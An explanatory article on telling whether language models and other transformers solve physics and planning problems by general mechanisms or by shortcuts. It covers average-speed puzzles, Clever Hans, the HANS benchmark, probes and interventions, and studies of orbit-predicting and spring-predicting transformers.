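# How to Tell Whether a Language Model Solves Physics and Planning Problems by General Mechanisms or by Shortcuts

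## What a shortcut is and how a test can reveal one

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. They also answer questions, often correctly, such as how far a thrown ball travels, how long a journey takes, or in which order to move a stack of blocks. A model may compute a right answer from the quantities that determine it, or it may use a shortcut, a simpler rule that agrees with the correct computation on questions like the ones in its training text. Right answers to familiar questions therefore don't show which method the model used. When a question departs from the usual pattern, a shortcut can give a wrong answer that is as fluent as a right one.

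The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes models that plainly fail at a task from models that seem adequate but prove unstable when the question changes slightly. The unstable models are harder to detect because they score well on ordinary exams.

A *heuristic* is a simple rule that gives right answers for a limited range of inputs. It is *latent* when the model uses it without stating it in its answer. A *shortcut* is a heuristic that works because of a regularity in familiar prompts and fails when that regularity is absent. A *general mechanism* computes the answer from the quantities and relations that determine it, so it stays correct when incidental features of the prompt change. A model can also use a *bag of heuristics*, many narrow rules whose combined outputs produce the answer without a single underlying algorithm.

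### One trip, four solvers

Suppose a car drives one leg of a trip at 40 km/h and another at 60 km/h. What was its average speed? The question has no answer yet, because average speed is total distance divided by total time:

average speed = (d₁ + d₂) / (t₁ + t₂), where each time is t = d / v.

If the car drives for an hour at 40 km/h and an hour at 60 km/h, it covers 100 km in two hours and averages 50 km/h, the plain mean of the two speeds. If it drives 60 km at each speed, the slow leg takes an hour and a half and the fast leg takes an hour, so it covers 120 km in two and a half hours and averages 48 km/h. This average is lower because the car spends more time at the lower speed. It is the harmonic mean of the two speeds, 2 / (1/40 + 1/60).

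One solver might always take the plain mean of the speeds, another might always take the harmonic mean, and a third might divide total distance by total time. The plain mean agrees with the third solver's general formula when the times are equal, and the harmonic mean agrees with it when the distances are equal. If nine out of ten exercises in a textbook involve equal distances, the harmonic solver gets 90 percent of them right without checking whether the distances are equal.

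Asking both versions of the question exposes both of these solvers, but not a slightly more sophisticated one that uses the plain mean when the prompt gives hours and the harmonic mean when it gives kilometres. Exposing that solver requires a trip for which neither mean is right, such as 30 km at 60 km/h followed by 60 km at 40 km/h. The legs take half an hour and an hour and a half, so the car covers 90 km in two hours, an average speed of 45 km/h.

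| Solver | One hour at each speed | 60 km at each speed | 30 km at 60 km/h, 60 km at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 50 | 50 (wrong) | 50 (wrong) |
| Harmonic mean | 48 (wrong) | 48 | 48 (wrong) |
| Picks a mean from the wording | 50 | 48 | 48 (wrong) |
| Total distance over total time | 50 | 48 | 45 |

A solver can answer 45 without dividing the distance by the total time. The answer may have been in its training text, or the solver may handle the driving correctly but leave out stops. If the driver rests for half an hour between the legs, the trip takes two and a half hours and the average speed drops to 36 km/h, but a solver that adds up only the driving times still gives 45. Passing a test rules out only the shortcuts that would have failed it. However many tests a solver passes, some rule will fit every answer so far and go wrong on the next question. With enough well-chosen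 questions, the remaining rules become so contrived that a general mechanism is the better explanation, though this is a judgement of plausibility and not a proof.

A stronger claim is that the language model answers using a *world model*, which is an internal representation of a system's state and how that state changes. For the car, this would be something like a running record of distance covered and time elapsed that the language model updates leg by leg. It can apply the formula without such a record, so evidence for a general mechanism is not necessarily evidence for a world model.

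### Why a high score on familiar questions settles little

An early example of a shortcut comes from a horse called Hans, who appeared to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him by controlling who knew the answer, and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly 98 percent of the time when the questioner knew it, and 8 percent of the time when nobody present had seen the card. When Hans wore large blinders, he got 89 percent of the answers right if he could see the questioner and 6 percent if he couldn't. He was reacting to a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then gave the cue on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14.

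*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that did very well on the standard test of recognising horses in photographs. The program relied partly on a source tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in its data. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the program's classification of a picture as a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from car to horse.

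*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder or less familiar conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures of this kind easily. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position. The stars were also larger than the moons, so counting white pixels would have worked too. Shape, size and position all give perfect scores on the familiar pictures, so testing on more of them, however many, would not show which rule the network uses.

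Test questions that resemble the training data are *in-distribution*, and questions that differ from it in some stated respect are *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. For example, a question about a sledge on a moon of Saturn has unusual vocabulary, but its arithmetic may be ordinary. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written, so calling a test OOD is not very informative without stating how its questions differ from the training data.

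Geirhos and colleagues say a good out-of-distribution test should have a clear shift, a well-defined right answer, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. Requiring difficulty makes sense for driving progress, but it seems doubtful for finding out how a model works, because it favours tests that models fail. A test that the model passes is just as informative if a plausible shortcut would fail it. Geirhos and colleagues also advise researchers never to attribute a result to a high-level ability when shortcut learning explains it adequately. That is a reasonable rule about who carries the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that the model uses the shortcut.

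*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known demonstration in language. It tested whether models could tell if one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding the passive, or by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The word-overlap rule would also wrongly accept that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge". In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues wrote a test set called HANS, in which this rule and two narrower versions give the wrong answer half the time. They tested four models that had scored well on the ordinary test, including BERT, a leading language model of the day. All four were nearly always right when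 the rules gave the correct answer. When the rules gave the wrong answer, accuracy was mostly under 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The models seem to have been mostly capable of doing better. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But when they left some sentence types out of these examples, the improvement carried over to those types only in part. BERT apparently replaced one shortcut with another. It got 0 percent on passive sentences that it should have accepted, probably because the new training data contained many passives that it should have rejected.

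McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, then trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test, the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On sentence pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor"), they scored between 0 and 66.2 percent. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntax and the rest as using something close to an unordered list of words. BERT is tiny by present standards, and these failures don't show what current models can do. But the experiment still shows that models with nearly identical scores on an ordinary test can reach their answers in quite different ways.

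### Tests that use only the answers

An *invariance test* changes a detail that cannot affect the right answer and checks that the output stays the same. For the last trip in the table, the average is still 45 km/h if the car is painted red, the driver is renamed, or both distances are doubled. If the solver's answer changes, its computation depends on something irrelevant. An unchanged answer shows much less, because the plain-mean solver gives the same answer under all of these changes and also under changes that should alter it.

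For that reason researchers also use a *paired test*: two nearly identical prompts with different right answers, with credit only if the model's answer changes as it should. "One hour at each speed" and "60 km at each speed" make such a pair. A solver that always answers 48 gets half the questions right but passes none of the pairs. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to everyday decisions, where a model may answer correctly only because it always favours the cautious option. They score the model by how far its choice shifts between the two versions. Sometimes the model's preference shifts too little to change its answer, but the *log-probability*, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer, can reveal the shift. A solver can still pass a paired test by a shortcut, as the one that chooses a mean from the wording does here, so Li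 and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour.

A *changed-rule test* replaces the familiar law with a different one, stated in the prompt, so that a recalled answer is wrong. Suppose a car travels 60 km at 40 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h, and the prompt defines "average speed", for this question only, as the mean of the speeds weighted by distance. The answer is 50 km/h, and a model that gives 48 has probably used the usual rule. Success shows that the model can apply a new rule. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have misread the instruction, or treated it as an error and corrected it, as a helpful person might. It makes sense to check separately that the model can state the new rule.

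Researchers can also keep the rule and enlarge the problem, for example from two legs to twenty. Dividing total distance by total time still works, whereas a recipe memorised for two legs does not. But longer problems also give more chances for error. A solver that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, completes a hundred steps correctly only about 37 percent of the time. Accuracy should therefore fall as problems grow even when the method is correct, so researchers need to check whether it falls faster than such errors would explain. *Reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer, may do better on long problems simply because they keep track of the steps.

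Another test is *transfer to a new task*. Suppose a car has driven 60 km at 40 km/h. How fast must it drive the next 60 km to average 80 km/h over the whole trip? No speed is high enough, because 120 km at an average of 80 km/h takes an hour and a half, and the first 60 km already took that long. Using the plain mean of the two speeds would give the wrong answer, 120 km/h. A model that works out that the task is impossible is using the relation between distance and time in a direction that the original question didn't require. However, this is an old puzzle, and the model may have encountered it before. A model that fails may lack something else the new task needs, such as a tendency to answer that a problem has no solution.

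A single wrong answer on any of these tests is not conclusive, because a model can correctly decide to divide total distance by total time and then add up the hours wrongly. But arithmetic slips tend to produce varied wrong answers, whereas a shortcut produces the particular one its rule predicts. Forty answers of 48 to the 45 km/h question would point to the harmonic mean, while forty different wrong numbers would point to bad arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues used this kind of reasoning when they gave part of HANS to human crowd workers, who averaged 76 percent. The workers were right 75 percent of the time where the first sentence implied the second and 77 percent where it didn't, but the models were nearly perfect on one group and close to zero on the other. The workers found the sentences difficult, but the word-overlap rule doesn't explain their errors.

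A shortcut can also give the right answer to an unfamiliar question. If a rocket flies for an hour at 4,000 km/h and an hour at 6,000 km/h, the plain-mean solver correctly returns 5,000 km/h. The numbers and the vehicle are new, but the two times are still equal. Geirhos and colleagues observe that a model carries over to new data only if the features it relies on still predict the answer there. A shortcut that relies on such features will therefore pass a test made of new questions.

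### Looking inside the model

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from them. In the car example, researchers could record the activations on several thousand trips and train a probe to predict the total driving time. If the probe also predicts the time for trips outside its training set, the activations contain the driving time in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

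Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews problems with probes. One is that the probe itself may learn the task. To test this, Hewitt and Liang compared a probe's score on the real property with its score on random word labels, which it can only memorise. The gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for more flexible ones, so some of the flexible probes' success was probably memorisation. The deeper problem is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a certain property was useless for the task, and found that a probe could still learn to predict it.

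Testing whether a model *uses* a quantity that it *encodes* takes a *causal intervention*, in which researchers edit or remove activations and see whether the output changes. They may copy activations from a run on another prompt (patching), delete them (knockout), or push them in a chosen direction (steering). In the car example, researchers would shift the activations for the 90 km trip until the probe reads three hours instead of two. If the model divides by that number, its answer should fall from 45 to 30 km/h. If the answer stays at 45, either the model doesn't use the quantity or it has another copy elsewhere.

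A model can encode information that has little effect on its answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, while the model followed an instruction to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Only about 12 percent of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Removing the features on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features flipped 6 percent when they were only on the probe's list, and 1 percent when they were chosen at random. The study tested one model on one task, and the flips went almost entirely from "True" to "False" without making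 the answers more accurate. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that the gap varies between models. Two Llama models scored relatively well both on reading out category relations and on changing the output by editing them, while in Qwen3 14B the relations were often readable but editing them had only a weak effect.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks a quantity, because the model may use information that the probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision model that counts objects. In its middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the final count, although a probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the last layers, a probe could read the count accurately from those positions, but changing the activations there did not affect the output.

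Interventions need controls, because a large enough edit breaks any model, and a broken model's changed answer is not evidence of how it normally works. Tiwari and colleagues therefore checked that every output was still a valid "True" or "False" and compared the result with random removals. Even a well-controlled intervention shows only that the model uses a certain quantity on the tested prompts, not that it combines that quantity with the others by the right law. For example, the solver that picks a mean from the wording contains a marker for "the prompt gives kilometres". Flipping that marker changes the answer for 60 km at each speed from 48 to 50, which shows that the solver uses the marker, but the solver still gets the 45 km/h trip wrong.

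## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

In the early 1600s the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse, with the Sun at an off-centre point called a focus. The rule predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but it didn't explain why orbits have this shape, and it was no help with other problems. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers tides and cannonballs. In Newton's law, the force between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them, with G a constant:

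F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Accurate forecasts of a planet's position don't show which method produced them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict simulated orbits, then tested whether it relied on the quantities in Newton's laws when given new tasks. As Keyon Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks."

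The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million parameters, but it was trained on coordinates instead of words. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the position of every body at intervals of a week or six months. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny. They measured positions in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and divided each axis into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of symbols, or tokens. The network trained on 20 billion of these tokens, learning to predict the next position.

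The model learned to predict orbits very accurately. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

### Testing how a model fills gaps

Many rules can fit a few examples, and a learner's tendency to favour some of those rules over others is its *inductive bias*. In Newtonian mechanics, everything about an orbit depends on its *state*, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The sensible rules are therefore the ones based on the state. If the network works from the state, it should also use the state when learning a new quantity from a few examples.

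To test this with the *inductive bias probe*, researchers choose a state that the model may have learned to track. They make many small datasets, each of which assigns outputs to inputs by a different function of that state. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset (train it a little further), then compare the copies' predictions on inputs outside those datasets. Several functions of the state may fit the same examples, so these inputs have no single right answer. The probe therefore measures which inputs the copies treat alike, not how accurate their predictions are. Vafa's earlier study of models trained on taxi routes, by contrast, judged them on the task they had learned.

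The simplest case is a frog on a row of lily pads, a picture that Vafa uses in the MIT article. The frog starts on pad 1 and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. The input x is a list of calls, and the state φ(x) is the pad where the frog ends up. Each dataset D labels every pad 0 or 1 at random, and m_D(x) is the prediction of the copy fine-tuned on D. The probe gives two scores:

R-IB = the average of 1[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

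D-IB = 1 − the average of 1[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

The bracket is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. R-IB therefore measures whether the model *respects* state, meaning it gives the same prediction for the same pad, and D-IB measures whether it *distinguishes* state, meaning it gives different predictions for different pads.

Suppose each dataset contains the examples "right, stay", with the label of pad 2, and "right, stay, right", with the label of pad 3. A model that tracks the frog's pad can learn both examples, and so can a model that counts the "right" calls and ignores "left". The table gives the counting model's predictions for three new inputs under each possible labelling.

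| Labels of pads 2 and 3 | "right" (pad 2) | "right, right, left" (pad 2) | "right, right" (pad 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two inputs end on the same pad, but their predictions agree in only two rows out of four, so R-IB is 0.5. Pairing each of them with the third input gives eight comparisons between different pads, and the predictions differ in two, so D-IB is 0.25. A model that tracks the pad would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5. Its D-IB can't be higher because two pads receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither score means much alone, since a model that always predicts 0 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

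The outputs for orbits are continuous, so the researchers measured how far apart two predictions were instead of whether they agreed. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each with a different weighted sum of the state's components as its output, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. For comparison, they fitted an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state as its input, to the same kind of data. They then graphed the distance between the network's predictions for two orbits against the distance between the oracle's. The points did not follow the 45-degree line, as they would have if the network generalized from the examples the way the oracle does. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

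### Five formulas for one force

In a more concrete test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the time steps. The correct force points at the Sun and grows stronger as the planet approaches it. The network predicted this poorly, while an oracle with access to the true states did well. The oracle found the two labelled states most like the new one and combined their forces, without any built-in physics. A model can therefore pass the test without Newton's formula if it can recognise which states are alike.

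The researchers then fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in 9,000 two-body systems. They used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to look for a formula that gives the network's predicted forces from the two masses and the distance. They repeated the search on five random samples of predictions, which they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula that the search found (F is proportional to ...) |
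|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, using piecemeal heuristics.

The formulas show that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but I would be wary of reading them as five laws.

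All five formulas come from the same fine-tuned network, which gives one prediction for each input. Formulas 2, 3 and 5 are also nearly constant. The cosine of any sine or cosine lies between 0.54 and 1, so these formulas vary by less than a factor of two, while the planets' masses in the simulation vary by a factor of 10,000. A search for short formulas may well return formulas like these when no short formula fits.

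Another difficulty is that a planet's path doesn't reveal its mass, which Newton's formula needs. A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a much heavier star. The fine-tuning data therefore included two labelled observations from every test system. Another network was also trained on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each body visibly moves the other. The probe's result was still poor, and the search returned a force proportional to m₁/e^r. This formula correctly has the force growing with one mass and shrinking with distance, but it omits the other mass and has the wrong dependence on distance.

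### Lily pads and Othello

The researchers also applied the probe to the lily pads and to Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in each. With two or three pads, the networks mostly respected and distinguished the frog's position, but the scores fell as the row grew. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that carries memory from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Yet every network's top prediction was always a legal move.

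In Othello, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9 percent of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer of the same design with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on 20 million games did not make the model more likely to group games by their board.

The errors had a pattern, though. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict moves can treat them as the same board. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing such boards, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that still allowed the right set of moves. The networks seem to have kept the information their task required and represented the rest less accurately. Vafa and colleagues connect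 this with a separate study of an Othello model's internals, which found that the model relied on a bag of heuristics.

They also fine-tuned networks to identify which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer with Othello training got 95.6 percent right, against 75.4 percent without it, and it was also better at comparing the halves of the board and counting discs along the edges. The games had evidently taught it a good deal about the board, although the probe, with its random labels and small datasets, barely detected this. Networks with better probe scores did tend to transfer better, with correlations between about 0.46 and 0.97, but very few networks were compared.

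### Three general language models

None of these networks had been trained on physics textbooks. In a small further experiment, the researchers tested three general reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet around a sun at the origin, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. The prompt called the values "outcomes" and didn't mention force.

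Most of the predictions were poor. In the July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, symbolic regression recovered the formulas F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

The task was solvable without knowing either mass. In the example prompt, the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), where r² is about 728. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 657, so a solver that guessed the inverse-square law would multiply the first outcome by 728/657 and get about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The poor predictions are therefore a failure to recognise a familiar law in unlabelled numbers.

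The recovered formulas add little to this. The prompt gave no masses, and in most of the five systems the force varied much less along the orbit than between systems. A formula fitted to all the predictions together will therefore mostly describe differences between systems, with mass serving to identify the system. Five systems is also a very small sample, and the models all date from the first half of 2025.

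### Fine-tuning may destroy what it tests

The probe relies on fine-tuning the network, which Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue, in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, can erase the physics the probe is meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer, but left the network frozen and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the linear probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The same kind of probe on the raw input reached only 0.45, so much of the linear probe's accuracy depended on the network's processing of that input. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

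They also found that fine-tuning made the planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read from the deeper layers, while mass remained as readable as before. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, as in the original test on our solar system. Training on such narrow data does little to preserve relations that hold across systems.

This is a serious objection to the force arrows. It is weaker against the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with varied stars. The comparison may also be uneven, since the linear probe seems to have been trained on more varied examples than the fine-tuned network. Internò and colleagues did not test whether editing the force in the activations changes the predicted orbit, so the network may not use that force.

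The two results are compatible because a network can contain a usable approximation of force and still not use it when learning a new task. That failure matters to a scientist who wants to adapt the network, regardless of what a probe can read from it. But it doesn't show that the network predicted orbits without an approximation of force.

Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks on simulated supernovae, which they predicted badly. Linear probes recovered almost nothing about the explosion's energy, with correlations of about 0.2 or less. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, most likely because the new examples taught the network to estimate the energy.

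### Ellipses with a long memory, forces with a short one

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the original network had not learned Newton's law. They first attributed the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts as an unrelated symbol with random numbers attached, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. They used a linear probe to try to read each bin's coordinate from the numbers the published network had learned for it, and got an R² of about 0.86. The network had the rough layout of space, but points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Such inaccurate positions make it hard to compute distances and the forces that depend on them.

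Fewer bins help. In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But this probe examined only the symbols at the network's input, and the later layers may repair some of the damage. The orbit forecasts were too accurate for the network to have had nothing better than four fuzzy clouds.

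The other remedy is to drop the bins and feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The original researchers had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. The network uses each predicted position as input for the next prediction, so after a few dozen steps its predicted orbit may run into the sun. They added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target position exact, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every amount of data they tried.

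This produced good forecasts but still no accurate representation of force. The last change was to the *context length*, the number of past positions that the network can use. Newton's law needs only two, because the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² × GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the star, M is the star's mass and Δt is the time step. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it toward the star. Kepler's method instead uses the whole history to work out the ellipse, and then continues along it.

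With a context of two positions, linear probes predicted the force from the network's activations with an R² of about 0.999. With a context of 100, the R² fell to about 0.9. For measurements of the ellipse, such as its length, width and orientation, the R² rose from about 0.9 with two positions to about 0.998 with 100. Both changes were gradual as the context grew.

The ellipse network also predicted better. Longer contexts reduced errors in forecasts over many steps, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. A hundred positions determine an ellipse well even if each is slightly off, whereas a network that takes one small step at a time carries every error into the next step. Someone choosing between the two networks by forecast accuracy would have picked the one that represented force less accurately.

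The first network plausibly calculates with forces and the second with ellipses, but without causal interventions this is an inference. A network using either method could also contain both kinds of information. The star's mass was always the same in these simulations, so a planet's position and velocity determine its entire ellipse, and its position alone determines its gravitational acceleration.

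The experiment shows that a transformer can come to represent force, but because the star's mass was held constant, it doesn't show that a shorter context would have fixed the original network. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but working out how strongly the star pulls on it takes at least a third. The stars in the original simulations ranged from half the Sun's mass to five times its mass, so a network limited to two positions could not have predicted those orbits accurately without some other information about the star's mass.

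### A push in mid-orbit

A model that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses relies on a real regularity, unlike a network that recognises horses by a source tag, which succeeds by accident. Planets move in ellipses to a very good approximation, and the ellipse follows from Newton's law. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats Kepler's ellipse as a gain in understanding because it replaced a list of observed positions with a compact geometric model that generates them.

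However, the ellipse works only while no force but the star's gravity acts on the planet. If something else pushes the planet, the two methods should give different predictions. Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, in units where its speed is also 1. After 50 recorded positions, a brief forward push raises its speed by 10 percent. By Newton's law, the planet then follows a new ellipse that takes it out to a distance of about 1.53, and each orbit takes about 42 percent longer.

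A network that predicts motion from force should be right again once it has two positions from after the push, because those give it the new velocity and the law of gravity hasn't changed. A network that fits one ellipse to the whole history has 50 positions on the old circle and only a few on the new path, so it should predict positions too close to the star until enough of the old ones have dropped out of its context. The new ellipse is well within the range of shapes in the training data of Liu and colleagues, so the test would be out-of-distribution only in that a single history contains parts of two orbits.

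The ellipse-fitter could still pass by giving more weight to recent positions, or by fitting an ellipse to just a few of them, which it might have learned to do because its training included predictions from short histories. Passing would then be evidence of flexible ellipse-fitting, not of Newton's law. A steady push from a rocket engine would be harder for it to handle, because the path would never settle into an ellipse. But a network trained only on gravity would have no representation of the engine's force, so even the force-based network would need to be given that force or infer it.

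Whether fitting an ellipse counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the range of questions. It is a general mechanism for predicting undisturbed orbits, since it uses quantities that determine the answer and works for new planets. It becomes a shortcut if the questions include planets that something might push, because a push breaks the regularity it relies on. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model with the underlying mechanism can handle situations radically unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

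A later paper, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), trained transformers of about the same size on binned coordinates and had some of them also predict the planet's angular momentum during training. Over five training runs, the added task cut the average squared error of the forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU. Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit, which is equivalent to Kepler's second law, that a line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the models learned Newton's description rather than Kepler's.

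Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on 25 force measurements per orbit and checked whether the predicted force pointed at the star, as it should. The score was the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is a right angle. The plain network averaged 0.34. A network that used positions relative to the star, and had extra training on how its activations should change as a planet moves, averaged 0.54. When the star's mass was doubled without further fine-tuning, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. These force results come from a single training run, but they suggest that the original difficulty persists, because even the better network's predicted force typically pointed far from the star. Christou and colleagues also varied how elongated the orbits were, but each planet still followed one undisturbed ellipse, so these tests could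 not distinguish between the two methods as pushing a planet would.

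## Moving objects: continuing a trajectory and using the laws of motion

A wall interrupts a ball's path much as a push interrupts an orbit. Suppose a ball moves at a steady 2 m/s towards a wall 3 m away, and a model has to predict its position every half second. The model could extrapolate, which means adding the current velocity times the time step to the current position:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v Δt

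Newton's laws give the same positions until the ball touches the wall, because until then no force changes its motion. After contact, the answer depends on how the ball and the wall push on each other.

| Time | Extrapolation | Bounce at full speed | Bounce at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1.0 s | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| 1.5 s (contact) | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 2.0 s | 4 m | 2 m | 2.5 m |
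| 2.5 s | 5 m | 1 m | 2 m |

A test that stops at 1.5 seconds can't distinguish these methods. A test that includes the bounce can detect the extrapolator, but not a model with the extra rule "reverse the velocity at a wall". Replacing the wall with a loose block three times as heavy as the ball can detect that model too. If the collision loses no energy, the ball comes back at 1 m/s and the block moves off at 1 m/s. The first three positions contain no information about how bouncy the wall is, so for the test to be fair, the model needs to get that information from somewhere else.

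### Springs in small transformers

An early attempt to identify a network's method came from Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* They studied a mass on a spring, which obeys

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0,

where x is the displacement, each dot stands for a rate of change, ω₀ sets how fast the mass oscillates and γ sets how fast the oscillation dies away. They trained 25 tiny transformers, of one to five layers, to predict the next position and velocity from the previous ones. These networks handled only numbers, not words.

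Without damping (γ = 0), the exact next state is

x′ = x cos(ω₀Δt) + (v/ω₀) sin(ω₀Δt)

v′ = v cos(ω₀Δt) − ω₀x sin(ω₀Δt)

The four coefficients in front of x and v form a table called the *matrix exponential*. A network could work them out from the history and then apply them to the latest state. Two other methods, the Taylor expansion and the linear multistep method, approximate the same step and work well only when Δt is small. For example, with ω₀ = 1 per second, a mass released from rest at x = 1 is at x = 0.54 one second later. A second-order Taylor expansion gives 0.50, and extrapolating at constant velocity leaves the mass at 1.

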